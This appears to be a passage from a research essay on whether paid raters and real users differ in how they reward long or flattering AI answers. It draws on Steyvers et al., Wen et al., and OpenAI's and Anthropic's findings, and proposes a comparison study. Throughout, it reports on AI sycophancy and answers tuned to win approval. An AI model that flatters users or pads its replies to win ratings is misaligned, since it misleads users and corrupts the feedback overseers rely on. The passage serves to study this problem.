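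Length seems to influence both study participants and users: Steyvers and colleagues' participants put more confidence in longer explanations, and leaderboard visitors vote for longer answers. Flattery probably influences users more than paid raters, because users have a reason to enjoy hearing that they are right, and a paid rater reading a stranger's conversation doesn't. This fits OpenAI's belief that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data weakened a signal that had restrained sycophancy, and the difference between Claude users' ratings and Anthropic's reward model. But neither company says that paid raters produced the signal it contrasts with users' ratings, so these cases don't prove that the two groups respond differently to flattery.

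The size of an effect is the result least likely to carry over from paid raters to users. The rise in false approvals that Wen and colleagues measured came from screened raters in a hurry, and a user with a real stake might check more carefully or trust more readily. Researchers could compare the two groups by taking questions with verifiable answers from real conversations, keeping the original users' ratings, and having paid raters judge the same replies. They would also need to include replies that users had not rated, perhaps by asking a random sample of the users who received them to rate them.
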